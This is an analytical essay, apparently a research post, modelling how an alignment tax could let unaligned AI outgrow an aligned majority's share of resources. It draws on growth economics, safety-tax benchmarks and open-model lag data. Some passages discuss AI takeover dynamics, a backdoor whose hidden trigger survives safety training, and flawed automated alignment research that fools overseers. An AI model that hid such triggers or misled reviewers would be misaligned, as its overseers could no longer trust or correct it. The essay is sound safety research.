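The number of times the economy doubles in each growth mode matters more for the resource share than how fast it doubles. Hanson attributes about nine doublings of world output to hunting and between seven and eight to farming. Over nine doublings, a relative gap of 10% would reduce a 99% share only to about 98%, whether the doublings took two million years or four months.

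### Costs measured in weeks

Doublings are a convenient unit if alignment slows growth by the same proportion at any speed. Some costs take a fixed amount of time instead. Suppose that people spend a week reviewing the aligned side's systems in every growth cycle, that a cycle otherwise lasts as long as one doubling of the faster side, and that growth stops during the review. Then:

relative gap = 1 week / (length of cycle + 1 week)

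| Faster side's doubling time | Relative gap | Time for a 99% share to fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 0.08% | 183,000 years |
| 1 year | 1.9% | 353 years |
| 1 month | 19% | 3 years |
| 1 week | 50% | 13 weeks |

When the cycle shortens from a year to a month, growth speeds up twelvefold, but the two sides become equal about 120 times sooner because each review takes up a larger part of the cycle and the cycles come more often. Caution that has almost no effect on resource share in today's economy could cause a decisive loss in a very fast one.

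As with aligning successive models, the week causes no loss if growth can continue in the meantime. If several teams can divide the work and finish in a day, the gap with monthly doublings falls from 19% to about 3%. But more staff cannot shorten a test that requires watching a system run for a week.

A growing economy could also run out of reviewers. Binder considers an economy in which humans still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining ones, so production could grow 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before it needed more people. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. An aligned side that kept people in those jobs to stay in control could not automate them, although it could let each person supervise more machines.

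Political responses take calendar time too. Suppose the relative gap is 20% and a government needs three years to pass and enforce a law against the faster side. If resources double every year, the aligned share falls from 99% to 98.5% in that time. If resources double every month, it falls to 40%, and the law's supporters may no longer have the power to enforce it.

Even a single delay can be decisive when growth is fast. Binder notes that a two-year head start means four times the production if output doubles every year. If output doubled every two weeks, two years would contain 52 doublings.

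Doublings are also the wrong unit if the growth-rate gap stays at one percentage point. Reaching equality then takes 460 years however fast the economy grows, which is 20 doublings if each takes 23 years and 460 if each takes one year.

### How many doublings are left

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. That is about 2 × 10^13 times as much, or 44 doublings. These would take about a thousand years at today's rate of economic growth, 44 years if energy use doubled every year, and less than four years if it doubled every month.

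Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, as Forethought points out, so at least 30 of the 44 doublings would need energy collected elsewhere. The table shows how much of a 99% share would remain after the faster side's first 14 doublings and after all 44.

| Relative gap (τ) | Share after 14 doublings | Share after 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
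| 10% | 97.4% | 82% |
| 20% | 93% | 18% |
| 50% | 44% | 0.002% |

The last column slightly overstates the aligned share. Because the unaligned side starts with only 1%, it doubles more than 44 times before the two sides together use the Sun's whole output. At a relative gap of 10%, it doubles about 48 times, and the aligned share at the limit is 77% instead of 82%. A gap of about 13% would give the two sides equal shares at the limit.

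On these assumptions, if alignment reduced the aligned side's growth rate by 1% of its value, the reduction would be almost harmless however fast the economy grew, because energy would run out long before the 663 doublings needed to halve that side's share. With a 20% reduction, the aligned side would lose most of its share before energy ran out, but only after more than half of the possible doublings. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

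Resources could grow past the energy limit if people learned to get more value from each unit of energy. A thousandfold improvement would allow another ten doublings. At a gap of 10%, the aligned share would be 70% after the faster side had doubled 54 times. Growth could also stop much earlier, for instance if nobody found a practical way to build industry in space. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, but finds enough minerals for economies far larger than today's.

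### What happens at the limit

When growth stops, the growth gap disappears. If each side's holdings are secure at that point, the aligned side permanently keeps whatever share it has left.

Forethought uses this point to explain how a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose better technology has raised one country to 90% of world output. Once its technology can't improve any further, other countries can catch up, and its lead fades. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's resources before they catch up, it keeps those resources. Similarly, an unaligned side that led only briefly could keep a large share of new resources if the two sides divided them during that lead.

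Shares can continue to shift after growth has stopped if the two sides still compete for a fixed stock. Suppose a tenth of all solar collectors wear out each year, and the unaligned side is 10% more effective for its size at winning the vacant sites. The aligned share then falls from 99% to half in about 470 years, only slightly longer than it would take with a growth gap of one percentage point.

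Beyond the solar system, travel time would limit how fast the economy could double. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars, enough for about 37 further doublings, but its far side is about 75,000 light years away. Even at the speed of light, those doublings would average about 2,000 years each. Each doubling would also take longer than the one before, because the volume of a region that expands in all directions at a constant speed grows with the cube of time.

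A small difference in speed need not compound in these conditions. If the two sides expand in separate directions and the aligned side travels 1% more slowly, the volume it has reached at any date is about 3% smaller than it would be at equal speed. Its odds therefore fall from 99:1 to 96:1 and stay there. The loss grows only if the faster side can cross into the slower side's path and claim what lies ahead, as Carlsmith's locust-like systems would.

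### When the larger side grows faster

Counting doublings in this way assumes that a side's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. In Forethought's model of accelerating growth, described earlier, it does. For a separate economy that starts with output Y₀:

output after t years = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here k measures how effectively output creates the means to produce more. Output in this formula becomes infinite after 1/(k × Y₀) years, so the formula can describe a real economy only for a limited time. Suppose two equally efficient sides start with 99% and 1% of output. When the larger side has grown a hundredfold, the smaller side has grown by only 1%, and the larger side's share has risen to 99.99%.

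If alignment lowers k by a fraction τ, the aligned side still gains share if its starting odds exceed 1/(1 − τ). It needs a starting share above 53% with a 10% loss of efficiency, and above 67% with a 50% loss. Below the threshold, it loses share at an accelerating rate. A 99% share would be far above both thresholds.

The conclusion changes if growth responds only weakly to size. Suppose the growth rate rises with the tenth root of output, so that an economy twice as large grows 7% faster. An economy 99 times as large grows 58% faster, enough to offset an alignment penalty of up to 37% of its growth rate. With a 50% penalty, the aligned side would need a starting share of more than 99.9% to keep its share from falling.

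Whether AI would produce this kind of growth is disputed. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay discusses Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's argument that growth can accelerate even if capital and research each have diminishing returns, as long as the two returns add up to at least one. They take the return to research as 0.32, so a return to capital of 0.68 would be enough. The essay replies that the return to research would fall as AI researchers multiplied. It cites evidence that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to sustain constant growth in GDP per person.

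The essay also argues that larger size can help one firm or city without helping the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it expands, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza don't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. By that argument, an aligned side that already owned nearly the whole economy would gain less from its size than the formula implies.

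According to *A note on historical economic growth*, the faster growth of the past two centuries could reflect either continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth. Hanson's best-fitting curve of continuous acceleration had an average error of 10%, while a sum of four exponential curves had an error of 1.8%. The sum should fit better because it has more adjustable parameters, but the continuous curve also reached infinite output in 2004, which is a serious problem for it. Even in Hanson's account, size may help, either because an economy needs a minimum size to enter a new mode or because its chance of discovering one rises with its size.

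The aligned side can benefit from its size only if it acts as one economy. If the 99 groups in Christiano's argument neither traded nor shared discoveries, none would have a size advantage, and each would grow more slowly than the AI because alignment slows its growth. With accelerating growth, the majority would do better to pool its resources than to split into groups that each imitate a smaller rival.

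The aligned side would also have to limit trade with the unaligned side to keep its advantage, which could be expensive. In Forethought's illustration, every country's output falls to a third when trade suddenly stops, because no country makes everything it needs. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. Forethought considers the spread of technology a more convincing objection, because a smaller economy can copy what a larger one discovers.

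A majority might also hesitate to exclude anyone. In another of Forethought's examples, 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the other 25 in the same way, so people who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could hold the bloc together. A common interest in keeping AI under human control might too, though it would not stop humans from competing with one another.

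### Economies of scale within one system

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gives a different reason why size could become more valuable. Today, the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, partly because employees have their own aims and managers have to monitor them. This stops companies from growing indefinitely. If all the workers were copies of an AI that served the chief executive, most of the costs of conflicting aims would disappear. Dai suggests that a country might put its whole economy under one such AI and outcompete countries that refused.

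The alignment researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but raised several objections. Workers who share a company's goals may still struggle to understand a very large, complicated plan. Laws already prevent companies from gaining too much power, and he saw no strong reason to expect that to change. Countries also don't disappear when they are less efficient than their neighbours. Dai replied that a large organisation could run its divisions almost as separate companies, and that inefficient countries would survive but gradually lose control of resources and bargaining power. He also recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and took this as a warning about predicting the future from theory, as he was doing.

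Dai's argument could favour the smaller side. If millions of people with different values own the aligned 99%, their AI systems still have to negotiate, check one another's claims and guard against cheating. An unaligned 1% of copies with the same goal could avoid much of that work. Its relative advantage would then come from having less disagreement to manage, as well as from skipping the work of making each AI safe.

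The aligned side could remove that disadvantage by putting everything under one AI that served a single leader. That would make the side's resource share safer, but almost everyone else might lose control over how the resources were used. Shah's main worry was stable authoritarian rule of this kind.

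## What if the cost shrinks as safety techniques mature?

People can respond to an alignment tax by accepting it or by doing research that reduces it, a distinction that LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* credits to Christiano. If the tax recurs and they only accept it, the aligned share keeps falling. But if research shrinks the tax quickly enough, the share levels off, even if the tax never reaches zero.

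The total loss depends on the size of the relative gap (τ) during each doubling. If τ is 20% during one doubling of the faster side and 10% during the next, the aligned side falls behind by 0.2 doublings and then by another 0.1. On a graph of τ against the number of doublings, these losses add up to the area under the curve:

odds after n doublings = starting odds × 2^(−area under τ over those n doublings)

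A 20% gap that lasts for five doublings halves the ratio of aligned to unaligned resources, and so does a 1% gap that lasts for a hundred. The starting value of the tax is therefore of little use for predicting the loss unless we also know how the tax changes over time.

### Four paths for the tax

Suppose that τ starts at τ₀ and halves every h doublings. The area under the curve then has a limit, and so does the loss:

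final odds = starting odds × e^(−τ₀ × h)

If the gap starts at 20% and halves every five doublings, the odds end at e⁻¹, or about 37%, of their starting value. An aligned share of 99% falls to 97%, and a share of 50% falls to 27%. For a 99% share to fall to 50%, the gap would have to take about 23 doublings to halve.

The tax could also fall more and more slowly. If it is 20% at the start, 10% after five doublings, 5% after 15 and 2.5% after 35, it equals 1/(t + 5), where t is the number of doublings since the start. The total loss then grows without limit, but so slowly that a 99% share takes thousands of doublings to fall to 50%.

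A third possibility is that research removes most of the tax but leaves a floor, perhaps because somebody always has to check the work. With a floor of 2%, the odds eventually halve every 50 doublings, however quickly the rest of the tax disappeared.

Finally, the tax could rise as systems become more capable. In the last row of the table, the tax starts at 2% but doubles every ten doublings. The aligned share starts at 99% in every row.

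| Path of the relative gap | Share after 14 doublings | Share after 44 doublings | Doublings until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 93% | 18% | 33 |
| 20%, halving every 5 doublings | 97.7% | 97.3% | never |
| 20%, falling as 1/t | 97.5% | 95.3% | 3,780 |
| 20%, falling toward a 2% floor | 97.4% | 95.6% | 267 |
| 2%, doubling every 10 doublings | 98.6% | 64% | 46 |

Of all the cases, the rising tax causes the smallest loss of resource share after 14 doublings, but the second largest after 44, behind the constant 20% gap. Forty-four doublings would raise humanity's energy use to the Sun's whole output.

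### Safety research on a calendar

Suppose researchers halve the tax every five years. If resources double every year, the tax halves once every five doublings, and an aligned share that starts at 99% eventually falls to 97%. If research progresses at the same pace but resources double every month, the tax halves only once every 60 doublings. The formula then multiplies the aligned side's odds by e^(−12), so its share drops below half after about three and a half years and eventually falls to 0.06%.

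The aligned side does worse if growth accelerates. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings, however many there are, then fit within ten years. A tax that started at 20% and halved every five years would stay above 5% throughout that decade, so the aligned side would lose at least a twentieth of a doubling with every doubling. After 44 doublings, its share would be about 92%.

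Safety research could keep up with a faster economy if AI did most of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten known alignment problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. The models they trained had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

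The best methods reduced all ten problems on tests the agents had never seen, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the problems. On those seven, the agents beat the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour each. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

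Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. With about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Published training pipelines for open models have used hundreds of thousands of examples or more. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only those ten problems, but the result suggests that development taxes could fall quickly for problems that people know how to measure.

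Work on other problems may not speed up in the same way. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after a system has been working for days, so each experiment would be slow and alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so its results could convince both people and AI systems while containing errors that neither notices. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. The measured alignment tax might be close to zero while resources that everyone counted as aligned were serving other ends.

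### What the measurements show

The best early evidence comes from language models of different sizes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without a long prompt of 14 example conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models much worse but noticeably improved the two largest. On Lambada, a test of predicting words in a text, the prompt caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size. Changes to the test's format mattered far more than the prompt, and Askell and colleagues caution that stronger interventions could still be costly.

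Training with human feedback produced a similar pattern. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), small models scored worse on many tests after the training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better than before on tests without worked examples, and the same as before on tests with them.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found losses in reading comprehension, translation and other tasks. They reduced the losses by mixing some of the original kind of training into the feedback stage. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on one test of everyday reasoning but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. Training it took 60 units of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, or less than 2%. (Leike's higher estimate of 5 to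 20% also covers staff and human feedback.)

The tax then became much larger with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained two versions of an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 1,000 safety examples. The examples for one version contained long reasoning about why a request was harmful, while those for the other had only a short fixed thought and a refusal. The table gives the average score on three math and science tests, and how often the model gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

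| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With long-reasoning safety examples | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but it reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training. The loss in reasoning ability also varied between models. With the long-reasoning examples, a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point on the science test, perhaps because the examples came from a closely related model. A third model lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

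Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the safety tax, not all of them designed for reasoning models. Merging the models from before and after training with human feedback performed best among several methods in a study that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes as the first comprehensive one on the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists a method for reasoning models that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the pretraining data and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

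In a prover-verifier game, one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Earlier research found that models trained this way were less accurate than models trained only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model purely for correctness and a second to translate its solutions into a checkable form without changing the answers. This should protect accuracy, but the second model has to run whenever somebody wants a checkable answer, so some of the tax would take the form of extra computation instead of lost accuracy.

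### Why these figures are not growth gaps

None of these studies tracks the same tax on the same tests from year to year as techniques improve. The tax fell with model size in 2021 and 2022, and a better training recipe reduced it for InstructGPT, but the reasoning models of 2025 lost more than the large models of 2022 had. Because these results come from different models, methods and tests, they can't establish either a falling or a rising trend. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly points out that studies in the wider literature all claim to measure the tax but examine quite different things. OpenAI's time to deployment did fall from nine months to three, but those are only two data points from one company.

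Turning a test score into a growth gap requires further assumptions. Suppose a model can try each problem repeatedly, its chance of success on each attempt equals its test score, and recognising a correct answer takes no resources. Huang's model would need 13% more attempts after training on the long-reasoning examples. If computing were the only input, it would produce 11% less. If only a tenth of its work were this difficult, the loss would be closer to 1%. But if nobody could tell which answers were correct, extra attempts would not help, and a single wrong answer might cause a loss greater than the whole computing bill.

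A more basic problem is that these experiments compare a model before and after safety training, not an aligned AI with an unaligned one. The "before" model has few if any goals of its own. An unaligned AI that competed for resources might have gone through the same training, learned to refuse the same requests and lost as much performance, while still using its gains for ends that people would not endorse. Resource share depends on any disadvantage that a truly aligned AI has and an unaligned one avoids, and none of these benchmarks measures that.

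### Could the tax be negative?

If alignment made AI more productive, the aligned side would grow faster than its unaligned rival. With a relative growth gap of −2%, an aligned side that started with half of all resources would have 65% after its rival's resources had doubled 44 times.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this is already happening in a limited way. Training with human feedback made models less toxic and so much more useful that every leading developer adopted it, including those with little interest in safety. The essay's other main example is rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, which it credits with improving both safety and performance. The essay expresses hope for techniques so useful that anyone who wants to compete has to use them.

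A commenter replied that the comparison should be with a model trained only to be helpful. Human feedback usually rewards helpful and harmless answers together, and rewarding helpfulness may account for the whole gain. An agent that checks the ethical consequences of a plan as well as its chance of success will always take slightly longer. Another commenter pointed out that a technique can raise performance and still be a tax if the same money would have raised performance more elsewhere.

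A third commenter raised the objection that matters most for resource share, which is that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while a safe version of very powerful AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The essay's defenders accepted this. A useful technique favours the aligned side only if its benefit can't be separated from alignment. Otherwise, the unaligned side can adopt the useful part.

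### Why more capable systems might cost more

Whether alignment gets harder as models grow may depend on the problem. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, describes the effort needed to fix each problem as proportional to N^α, where N is model size. If the total budget grows in proportion to N, the share needed for the fix shrinks when α is below 1 and grows when α is above 1.

Canale estimated α at about 0.6 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78) from published data on small text classifiers trained to resist attacks. The compute needed for this training fell from about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. At that rate, the percentage halves every 2.5 doublings of model size. However, the smaller models went through more rounds of training against attacks that intensified more slowly, which probably made protecting them appear to need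 more compute than it did.

In a second study, Canale trained open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was about zero for correcting false answers and 0.48 for risky statements about matters such as power and survival. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but that estimate is too uncertain to tell whether the exponent is above or below 1. The first two exponents rose toward 1 among the largest models, so fits to the whole range may be too optimistic.

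A mathematical result in the same paper explains why that could happen. If several problems each follow their own power law, the one with the largest exponent eventually dominates, and this is hard to predict from small models. Suppose one correction takes 9% of the budget and has an α of 0.6, while another takes 1% and has an α of 1.15. The combined cost falls from 10% to about 3.3% over the first eight doublings of model size, so researchers would see it shrink for most of the programme's first decade. It then rises, passing 10% again after about 22 doublings.

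A developer who doesn't know what to look for may be unable to fix some failures with any amount of resources. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in models of five sizes, to be set off by a secret trigger. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger was enough to remove the behaviour. When the examples didn't include the trigger, the behaviour survived safety training at four of the five sizes. Canale makes no claim about whether costs are rising for today's most capable models.

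New kinds of training could also widen the gap again after research has narrowed it. In Huang's experiment, training a model to reason raised its rate of harmful answers from 17% to 60%, which undid much of the earlier safety work. Suppose every such advance reset the relative gap to 20%, and research then halved it every five doublings until the next advance ten doublings later. The gap would average about 11%, and an aligned share of 99% would fall to 76% after 44 doublings and to half after about 61, even though the gap was shrinking except when an advance reset it.

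## Does copying let the slower side keep up?

If unaligned AI grows faster because it has better technology, the aligned side can try to copy that technology. Christiano's argument relies on something similar, in which each aligned group imitates whatever works for the AI. In what economists call catch-up growth, a poor country can sometimes improve its productivity faster than a rich one because it has more left to copy.

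### How far behind a copier settles

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) uses American farmers as its starting example. Educated farmers adopted profitable new methods earlier because they could judge from farm journals and government advice which ones were promising. Less educated farmers were prudent to wait until their friends had succeeded with a method.

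Nelson and Phelps proposed two models of this process. In the first, followers adopt each technique a fixed time after its invention. In the second, they improve faster the further behind they are. In both models, the followers' technology eventually improves at the same rate as the best available technology, but stays behind it as long as the best keeps improving.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, extended the second model to followers that also invent things themselves. They compared several rules for how copying depends on distance from the leader. The easiest to work with uses the log gap, which is the natural logarithm of the leader's productivity divided by the follower's. If the follower's own productivity growth is d slower than the leader's, and copying closes a fraction c of the log gap each year, then:

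yearly change in log gap = d − c × log gap

The gap stops growing when the two terms on the right are equal:

final log gap = d / c

With d at one percentage point a year and c at 10%, the final log gap is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. The follower settles at e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of the leader's productivity and falls no further behind. Without copying, it would have only 37% of the leader's productivity after a century.

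When the follower is far behind, copying adds more to its growth under the exponential rule than under the log rule. Under the logistic rule it adds less, because distant technologies are harder to adopt, and it can never add more than c. For each rule, the table shows the follower's final productivity as a percentage of the leader's, if the follower's own growth is one percentage point slower.

| Copying rate (c) | Exponential rule | Log-gap rule | Logistic rule |
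|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 2% | 67% | 61% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 14% | 0% |

All three rules lead to the same conclusion when copying is fast. When copying is slow, the follower either ends up with a third of the leader's productivity or falls behind forever, depending on the rule. Under the logistic rule, copying lets the follower keep up only if c is greater than d.

A faster-moving leader also leaves followers further behind. In Nelson and Phelps's second model, a follower that invents nothing and has a copying rate of 10% a year ends up with 83% of the leader's productivity if the leader improves by 2% a year, but only 13% if the leader's productivity doubles every year. A side that copies fast enough to stay close to the leader in today's economy could therefore fall far behind in one transformed by AI.

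### Equal productivity growth is not enough

These models describe productivity, but resource share depends on how quickly each side accumulates capital. In an AK economy, where output is proportional to capital, a constant gap in productivity produces a lasting gap in growth.

Suppose the leader initially adds 10% to its capital each year and loses 5% to wear, so it grows at 5%. A follower with 90.5% of the leader's productivity adds only 9.05% and, after the same wear, grows at 4.05%. The growth gap is 0.95 percentage points, even though productivity now improves equally fast on both sides. The gap widens over time because both sides add a larger percentage to their capital each year, while the follower's percentage stays at 90.5% of the leader's.

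In this example, the two sides start equally productive, but the unaligned side's productivity grows by 2% a year and the aligned side's by 1%, not counting what it copies. Without copying, an aligned share of 99% would fall to 50% in about 67 years. If the aligned side closed 10% of the log productivity gap each year, the same fall would take about 119 years, so copying would slow the loss but not stop it.

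In an economy that still depends on labour, with a capital share of one third, the same productivity shortfall would eventually reduce the aligned share only from 99% to 98.8%.

Copying can also limit the loss in an AK economy if it eventually closes the productivity gap, which would happen if technology stopped improving. In the example, if neither side made further discoveries once the aligned side had settled 9.5% behind, the aligned side would copy the technology it still lacked. With additions to capital still at 10% a year, its resources would fall by about another 9% relative to its rival's before its productivity caught up.

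### A fixed delay

The loss is also limited if the aligned side follows the same growth path as its rival but reaches each point on it a fixed time later. The delay has to apply to everything, including chips and factories as well as the designs for them. Then:

ratio to an undelayed side = 2^(−delay / doubling time)

With a four-month delay and a doubling time of one year, the aligned side always has about 79% (2^(−1/3)) of the resources it would have had without the delay. The next table shows how this changes an initial aligned share of 99%.

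| Doubling time | Resources with a 4-month delay | Aligned share | Resources with a 7-month delay | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 99% | 99.0% | 98% | 99.0% |
| 1 year | 79% | 98.7% | 67% | 98.5% |
| 3 months | 40% | 97.5% | 20% | 95.2% |
| 1 month | 6% | 86% | 0.8% | 44% |

None of these losses grows over time. With monthly doublings, however, a seven-month delay would cost the aligned side its majority at once.

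A delay that affects only technology works differently. The aligned side grows at the rate its rival had four months earlier, so it loses ground only while growth is speeding up. The total loss depends on how much growth speeds up and not on how long the contest lasts:

odds = starting odds × e^(−delay × rise in the growth rate)

If growth accelerated from a doubling every 23 years to one every year, a four-month delay would reduce the aligned side's resources by about 20% relative to its rival's. For the same delay to reduce the aligned side's share from 99% to 50%, resources would have to double every 18 days. With a five-year delay, a doubling time of about nine months would be enough.

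### What happened between countries

*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1997) explains catch-up by the cost of copying, which over some range is lower than the cost of inventing. As followers approach the leader, copying becomes more expensive and their growth slows. In the long run, discoveries in the leading economies determine the world's growth rate.

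Benhabib and Spiegel compared the rules for copying using data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. Their results favoured the logistic rule, under which some followers never catch up. They estimated that in 1960 a country's adults needed an average of at least 1.78 years of schooling for its productivity to grow faster than that of the United States. Twenty-seven countries fell short, and 22 of them were further behind 35 years later. Most of the others caught up to some extent, and Taiwan, Singapore, South Korea, Hong Kong and Thailand were among those that caught up most.

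The 22 failures are a less impressive prediction than they look, because Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth. Their preference for the logistic rule also depended on measuring schooling in 1960. When they used average schooling over the period instead, the data no longer clearly distinguished the rules.

Access to technology does not by itself raise productivity growth. Xu (2000), in *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth*, studied American companies operating in 40 countries between 1966 and 1994. The technology these companies transferred raised productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones. Xu found that a country needed a minimum level of education and skills to benefit.

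This problem seems unlikely to affect an aligned side with 99% of the world's resources, because it would have most of the trained engineers and advanced laboratories. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* finds strong evidence that technology spreads between countries, but it also has a more worrying finding, that productivity differences persist in the long run because of geography and institutions. Both are harder to copy than machines. Restrictions that keep AI aligned could act like institutions, creating a lasting difference in what each side can do with the same technology.

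Benhabib and Spiegel also warn that catching up in productivity doesn't guarantee catching up in income, because a country must attract physical capital too.

### How quickly AI developers copy

The best evidence on copying in AI comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers of closed models let customers use them but keep the parameters private. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of ability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

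For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. This test is generous to the open models, and requiring the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher would raise the lag to six months. Epoch AI adds that its estimate may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest.

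In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from the previous November. These results put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

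AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cautions that the results apply only to cyber capabilities and don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

This is very fast by the standards of national economies. Under the log-gap rule, a follower that invents nothing ends up 1/c years behind, so a lag of ten years implies a copying rate of 10% a year, and a lag of four months implies a rate 30 times as high. But open developers also make their own discoveries, so copying alone does not explain their short lag.

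The lag has also stayed short for years. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Individual lags are much less predictable. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both claims could be true, since a model can score well on general tests without matching its rivals at hacking.

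A developer can be only slightly behind in ability and still have far fewer resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, combined. Z.ai's revenue that year was $105 million. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of over $65 billion by August 2026, while describing the newest open models as capable of much of the same work. Even if Z.ai doubled its revenue again in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, it would earn only about 1/300 of that rate. Revenue exaggerates the difference, because anyone can run open models and their developers therefore give away much of the value they create. But companies that copy their rivals' abilities within months clearly still lack their rivals' data centres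 and customers.

### Secrets and factories

Copying an AI system can mean rebuilding it from published information, hiring people who worked on it, or training a new model on its outputs. Epoch AI gives examples of how quickly developers can rebuild a system from published information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

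A developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still have to train a model, which might take three months. Knowing the method doesn't remove the need for experiments either. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

Training on a rival's outputs, loosely called distillation, may cut the computing needed several-fold. But a small copy loses much of the original's ability. On a test of difficult science questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage in computing but doesn't eliminate it.

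An aligned majority would usually have more computing than its rival, so this limit would affect it less than it affects Z.ai. Secrecy could be a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI notes that leading developers could prevent distillation by keeping their most powerful models to themselves or restricting them to chosen customers. A commercial developer gives up sales by withholding its models. An unaligned AI seeking resources for its own ends might have less reason to reveal its best methods, if it could earn money by using them to make ordinary goods. If it did its own AI research, it could also use a secret improvement to find the next one before anyone had copied the first.

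The faster side can copy too. Epoch AI points out that leading developers learn from smaller ones, especially when the smaller ones publish their work, and that a trick available to both sides leaves the gap unchanged. The aligned majority would therefore gain no lasting advantage from making more discoveries if the unaligned side adopted each one a few months later. Aligned owners could keep their discoveries secret, though this would be harder for millions of independent companies than for a single AI.

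### What the aligned side would refuse to copy

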